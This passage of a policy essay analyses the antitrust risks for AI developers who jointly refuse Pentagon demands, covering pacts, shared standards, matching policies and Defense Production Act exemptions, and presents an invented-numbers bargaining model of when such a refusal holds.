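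The measures that would make an AI pact work would also make it easier to attack. Felstead makes this point about a proposed joint pause in AI development. Members would need firm commitments, a way to check on each other and penalties for those that defect, and each of these would be evidence of an agreement to limit what they sell. The Pentagon could also buy from any capable developer the pact left out, but a pact that covered all of them would give its members the market power that makes courts most suspicious.

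X's defeat should give AI developers little reassurance. X was a seller whose customers had stayed away, and it could not explain how that weakened competition. The Pentagon would be a customer complaining that rival sellers had agreed not to compete for its business, which is the usual kind of antitrust injury. A pact meant to shield developers from the government would therefore give the government another way to punish them. Federal law lets the US government sue for three times its losses as a buyer, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges.

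One can reasonably argue that courts would be more lenient. The pact would not raise prices, and the Pentagon could still buy the same models for everything else. In *Missouri v. National Organization for Women* (1980), the Eighth Circuit ruled that the Sherman Act did not cover a convention boycott of states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, because the boycott's aim was political. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Third Circuit told a trial judge to seriously consider the social benefits of a financial aid agreement among elite universities. Felstead adds that the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who neither buy nor sell it, so a court might judge a carefully monitored agreement more charitably.

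But the women's organisation was not selling anything to Missouri, and the universities could argue that their agreement gave poorer students more choice. AI developers would find it harder to deny a commercial benefit. The main attraction of a pact is that a member can refuse the Pentagon without losing the contract to a rival, and a court could easily treat that as the protection from competition that Section 1 forbids. A pact might survive a legal challenge, but a company's lawyers could not guarantee that in advance.

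### A published standard

The second design is a published standard that each developer may adopt or ignore. *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) is the main case on standard-setting bodies. A private association wrote an electrical code that many state and local governments turned into law. In 1980, makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes for wiring, and the proposal failed by four votes. The steel companies said they were only trying to influence legislation. The Supreme Court replied that a private body whose members have a financial interest in the result is not a legislature.

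The Court also recognised that standards can help buyers and competition if experts write them on the merits, under procedures that stop members with a stake in the result from controlling it. AI developers could apply this by letting military users, independent researchers and civil liberties groups help write model clauses on surveillance and weapons. The standards body would not require anyone to use the clauses or punish a company that rejected them.

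GARM had a voluntary standard too, and critics attacked the group mainly over what its members allegedly said to one another about particular platforms. A body for AI would be safer if its members never discussed a particular contract or agency, though it would still give them limited protection. Amodei could have answered Hegseth's remark about other vendors by citing a shared standard that several of them had endorsed, but any of those vendors could still have signed the Pentagon's contract.

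Developers could adapt a compromise that Felstead describes for a joint pause, in which each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. He thinks this is more defensible than a direct pact. But a court could still see an agreement among all of them if one member's conduct automatically changes what the others may sell.

### Policies that happen to match

In the third design, each developer decides for its own reasons, without any agreement, to forbid the same uses, as the drug manufacturers did. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that competitors do not violate Section 1 just by behaving alike, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) it required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

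Companies can agree without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent film distributors a letter that demanded new terms and listed all of them as recipients. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same letter and that the plan would work only if most of them accepted. They accepted, and the Court inferred a conspiracy.

A lawsuit against the leading AI developers now relies on a similar idea. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on September 12, 2026 urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies. They accept that each company may slow down on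 its own but argue that the companies may not agree with one another to do so.

In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some of the discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

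The suit may fail, but it shows that publicity is a weak defence. Developers who wanted matching bans on surveillance would do better to explain their own reasons than to invite rivals to join them. They should also avoid the clauses in some safety frameworks that tie a company's safeguards to its competitors'. A ban that makes business sense only if everyone else adopts it looks like part of an agreement. Anthropic could answer that suspicion well, since it kept its two bans after its rivals had signed, when refusing was plainly bad for business.

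### Asking the government for permission

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had considered using to compel Anthropic, also contains a defence to antitrust claims. Section 708 lets officials work with competing companies on a "voluntary agreement" that helps national defence, and companies that follow the agreement can cite it if sued. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic.

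The defence applies only if the government approves the agreement. The sponsoring official has to certify that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Developers who wanted to refuse the Pentagon would need the president's appointees to declare that their refusal helped national defence. An administration could more easily use section 708 to approve a plan for supplying models on its terms.

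Congress has considered a narrower antitrust exemption for AI. Senators tried to add one to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), and on July 23 members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the bill covers six kinds of risk, including biological and cyber weapons, theft of models by hostile states, and AI that people cannot oversee or switch off. Developers could share information about these risks and jointly delay a model's release, after notifying the Justice Department.

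Mass surveillance by the US government is not on the list. An autonomous weapon might count if its users could not switch it off. But the bill protects delays in developing or releasing a model, not bans on one customer's use of a finished model.

Current guidance offers less than that. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), but had issued nothing on AI security by the time Just Security's article appeared. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but an answer often takes months. Federal guidance also wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who did much of the damage to the alliances.

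This uncertainty already limits cooperation that the government wants. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter Chinese companies that copy American models. If those concerns deter developers from that discussion, they are unlikely to discuss refusing the Pentagon.

Some lawyers think the companies are too cautious. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, and several thought courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the rule of reason. But one warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and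 another doubted that the engineers' case allows judges to weigh safety against competition at all.

The officials who would grant an exemption are sceptical too. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration called their exemption request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Both were reacting to a proposal to slow down AI development, and would presumably be more hostile to a request for permission to jointly refuse the Pentagon.

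Congress could remove the antitrust problem by writing the restrictions into law, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Developers may lobby together for such a law, and if it passed they would no longer need a pact.

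## When would a joint refusal hold? A worked example

Even if the leading developers found a lawful way to keep the same restriction, the government would still compare their restricted models with whatever else it could get. Each developer would still weigh what it would lose by holding out against what it would lose by giving in. A small bargaining model, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how these two decisions affect each other.

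### The government's choice

Suppose the government values the best model at 100 without restrictions and at 90 with them. The difference of 10 covers the uses the government would lose and its dislike of letting a supplier set limits. It values the best rival model at 95 without restrictions, and the best model from anyone outside the standard at 75. All the models cost the same.

If only the leading developer refuses, the government compares its 90 with the rival's 95 and buys from the rival. If the rival refuses too, the best alternative is the outside model at 75, so the government accepts the restrictions. But if the outside model improves to 92, the government buys that instead, and the joint refusal fails even though every member kept to the agreement.

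A refusal holds if the developer's lead over the best unrestricted alternative is larger than the value the buyer loses to the restrictions. Acting alone, the leading developer has a lead of 5, which is too small to sustain restrictions that take away 10. The standard raises that lead to 25 because the rival is no longer an unrestricted alternative. The leader could still keep a restriction alone if the government lost less than 5 from it. If officials valued a use at 30, they would turn to the outside model even if every leading developer refused to allow it.

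Replacing a supplier also takes work. If that work reduced the value of the rival's model to the government by 8, to 87, the leader could refuse alone for a while. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). That protection lasted months, and the next developer to refuse will probably have less protection because the department now has several suppliers.

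### The developer's choice

A developer under pressure has four things to weigh, measured here on a separate scale. If it gives in, it gains the contract (V) but damages its reputation and its relations with staff (R), and it suffers whatever sanction the shared standard imposes (S). If it holds out, it loses the contract and suffers the state's penalty (P). It therefore keeps its restriction if

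R + S > V + P

With R = 4, V = 3 and P = 8, the sanction has to be greater than 7. If the courts reduce P to 0, the developer keeps its restriction without any sanction, because R is greater than V.

P is the largest of these numbers because the business Anthropic stood to lose in 2026 was worth far more than its Pentagon contract. R is harder to estimate. A week before the deadline, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) suggested that companies might fear staff revolts like Google's in 2018, but the protests that followed did not visibly change any contract. R may also shrink as more companies give in, because engineers who want to resign over a military contract will have fewer places to go.

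The courts have offered only partial protection so far, since Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it. Suppose a developer therefore expects a penalty of 4 instead of 8. Its reputation alone would not make it hold out, because 4 is less than 3 + 4. Adding a sanction of 4 would not be enough without help from the courts, because 4 + 4 is less than 3 + 8. With both the sanction and the courts' partial protection, the developer holds out, because 4 + 4 is more than 3 + 4.

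Courts and a shared standard also protect against different things. A court can stop the government from punishing a developer, but it won't make the government buy a restricted model when a rival offers a better deal. A shared standard can keep rivals from making that offer, though it doesn't prevent the punishment. If courts do prevent it, the standard can work with milder sanctions, which are easier to defend under antitrust law.

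### The temptation to defect

The contract becomes more valuable to a defector as more competitors refuse. The only developer selling without restrictions might win all of the government's business. If that raised V from 3 to 9, the sanction would have to be greater than 5 to deter the developer from defecting, even if the courts had completely removed the state's penalty.

The second-best developer has the most to gain by dropping the restriction. While everyone keeps it, the government buys the leader's model at 90 and the runner-up sells nothing. If the runner-up drops the restriction, its model is worth 95 and wins the contract. A standard can therefore protect the leader's sales at the runner-up's expense. Similarly, xAI, which had no classified business to lose, was the first to accept the Pentagon's terms.

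Buying from several developers at once makes a lone refuser easier to replace, but it also gives each supplier some business that a successful joint refusal would preserve. The Pentagon's new policy of using several models might therefore make rivals slightly more willing to join a standard.

The economist Mancur Olson described the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. Olson expected small groups to do better, and thought large ones usually needed individual rewards or penalties, like S in this example. There are only a few frontier developers, which should help. But a developer that defects from a joint refusal not only free rides but also makes the others' sacrifice pointless, because it sells the government what they withheld.

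### When the state wants restraint

Much of the economic theory of self-regulation concerns codes that satisfy a government. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements that polluters make with regulators because of the threat of legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, assumed that consumers find it costly to organise politically. Companies can then restrain themselves just enough that consumers no longer think a campaign for a law is worth the trouble. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership went up, which fits their theory.

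In these cases the state's penalty falls on companies that reject the restraint, so P moves to the other side of the inequality:

R + S + P > V

With the same numbers, 4 + 8 is far more than 3, and the code needs no sanction of its own.

This comparison makes satisfying codes look slightly stronger than they are, because a new law would usually affect the whole industry and each company could leave the effort to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a collective target, and found that some companies still have a reason to take part even when others free-ride. That is encouraging for a small group of polluters, because a factory that stays out does not undo the members' cuts. A small group of AI developers is more fragile, because a capable outsider can completely undo its refusal.

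### How agreement weakens a standard

Developers also have to agree on what the standard requires. Suppose three of them would accept restrictions up to strength 5, 3 and 1 respectively. If all three must agree, the standard is 1, because the most reluctant developer vetoes anything stronger.

Political scientists call this the law of the least ambitious programme, after Arild Underdal's work on international cooperation. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, point out that it applies to unanimous decisions, while many international bodies use some form of majority voting. If the three developers decided by majority vote, they would adopt a standard of 3. But the third developer could leave, and the government could then use its model instead of the others'.

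To compare these arrangements, suppose that each unit of a restriction's strength reduces a model's value to the government by 2, so a restriction of strength 5 lowers the value of the best model from 100 to 90. The developer with the best model is also the one willing to accept a strength of 5.

| Arrangement | Strength | Best restricted model | Best alternative | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
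| All three, by unanimity | 1 | 98 | 75 | Accepts the restriction |
| All three, by majority, and nobody leaves | 3 | 94 | 75 | Accepts the restriction |
| Two members, with a strong third developer outside | 3 | 94 | 95 | Buys from the third developer |
| Two members, with a weaker third developer outside | 3 | 94 | 85 | Accepts the restriction |
| The leader alone | 5 | 90 | 95 | Buys from a rival |

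A strict club with fewer members works only if the developers it leaves out are well behind its members. In 2026, a club of Anthropic and one rival would have left the Pentagon at least two other leading developers to choose from.

Everybody joins the unanimous standard and the government accepts it, but the leader could have kept a restriction of strength 1 without any help, because its model would still have been worth 98 against the rival's 95. The weak standard does help a little by lowering the value of the rival's model to 93. The leader can now keep a restriction of strength 3 on its own, since its model would still be worth 94. A low common minimum can therefore be useful to a stricter developer, as long as it leaves that developer free to go further.

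Hollowing out can happen as a standard gains members. If the first two developers start with a standard of 3 and then admit the third under a unanimity rule, they may have to lower it to 1. Outsiders could easily mistake the change for progress, because the standard keeps its name and has one more member.

Unanimity can also preserve a strict standard that already exists. Hovi and Sprinz note that when negotiators fail to agree, an earlier arrangement often stays in force. If the founders made 3 the starting point and required everyone's consent to change it, the third developer could not weaken it alone after joining. But it might refuse to join on those terms, and the founders would then have to decide whether they could manage without it.

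### Open-weight models and in-house systems

Developers have less control over the outside model's value, 75 in the example, than over any other number. A developer that releases an open-weight model and later joins the refusal cannot take the model back, because customers may already have downloaded it.

The best open-weight models are now only months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on December 3, 2026. The best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

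Kimi scores about 92 percent as high as Claude, but a government would not necessarily value it 92 percent as much, because the index doesn't measure how much a department cares about security, technical support or the country a model comes from. The gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag of open models at four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Open models may therefore be somewhat weaker in practice than their public scores suggest.

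The Pentagon is unlikely to run a Chinese model on its classified networks, so Ergo is probably the better measure of its options. By that measure, a joint refusal that began today would keep the current best capabilities from the Pentagon for about six months. The closed models would also have improved by then, so the Pentagon would still be behind.

How much that matters depends on the use. The newest model could be worth a great deal in a cyber operation against a skilled opponent. Combining purchased location data with financial records may not require the newest model, and once an open model is good enough, the leading developers' refusal no longer prevents it. The outside option could therefore be worth 75 for the cyber operation and more than 90 for the data analysis, and a ban on mass surveillance might stop working in practice before other bans do.

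The department is already working on these alternatives. Emil Michael called its work with open-source suppliers "a new effort here at the department" (Breaking Defense, 2026). In June, Palantir announced a product that lets agencies deploy and control NVIDIA's open Nemotron models themselves (Edwards, 2026).

An in-house model would give the government even more independence, but there is less evidence of one. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes Stanley saying the department was bringing several models into "government-owned environments". That means the government owns the computers, not that it trained the models. Adapting an open-weight model would achieve something similar much more cheaply.

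### Secrecy, repeated dealings, compulsion and politics

The example assumes everyone can see who gives in, but military contracts are often secret. If the other members had a one in four chance of discovering a defection, the developer would count only a quarter of R and S. With the original numbers, the sanction would have to exceed 40 instead of 7, and a voluntary standard is unlikely to impose one that large.

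The government may also consider later contracts. It loses 15 by rejecting a joint refusal, because its outcome falls from 90 to 75. But if rejecting it broke the standard and removed restrictions that would reduce the value of two later contracts by 10 each, the government would gain 5 overall. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in March 2026 some officials privately believed Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence. The department excluded the company anyway, which suggests that it was willing to accept a loss to establish the principle, though anger may explain the decision just as well.

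Repeated dealings can help the developers too. A member that expects the government to make another demand next year has a reason to uphold the standard now, because it may need the others' support then. The risk of losing that support works like a sanction, although nobody has to impose it.

The government could also try to force the leading developer to supply its model without restrictions. If it succeeded, it would get the full 100, minus the legal and political downsides. Compulsion makes sense against a lone refuser only if those downsides are below 5, because the government can get 95 from the rival. It makes sense against a joint refusal if they are below 10. A successful standard therefore makes compulsion more attractive, and an order that covered every supplier would leave the members able to bargain only over how willingly they obeyed.

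Politics can change any of these numbers. In a war, officials might value a restricted model at only 70, and the same joint refusal would then fail against an outside model worth 75. A new administration that opposed mass surveillance might not mind the restriction. The penalty could also change if the full D.C. Circuit rehears Anthropic's case. Developers could reasonably join a standard they expected to last only two years if they thought the officials opposing it would leave office before the open models caught up.
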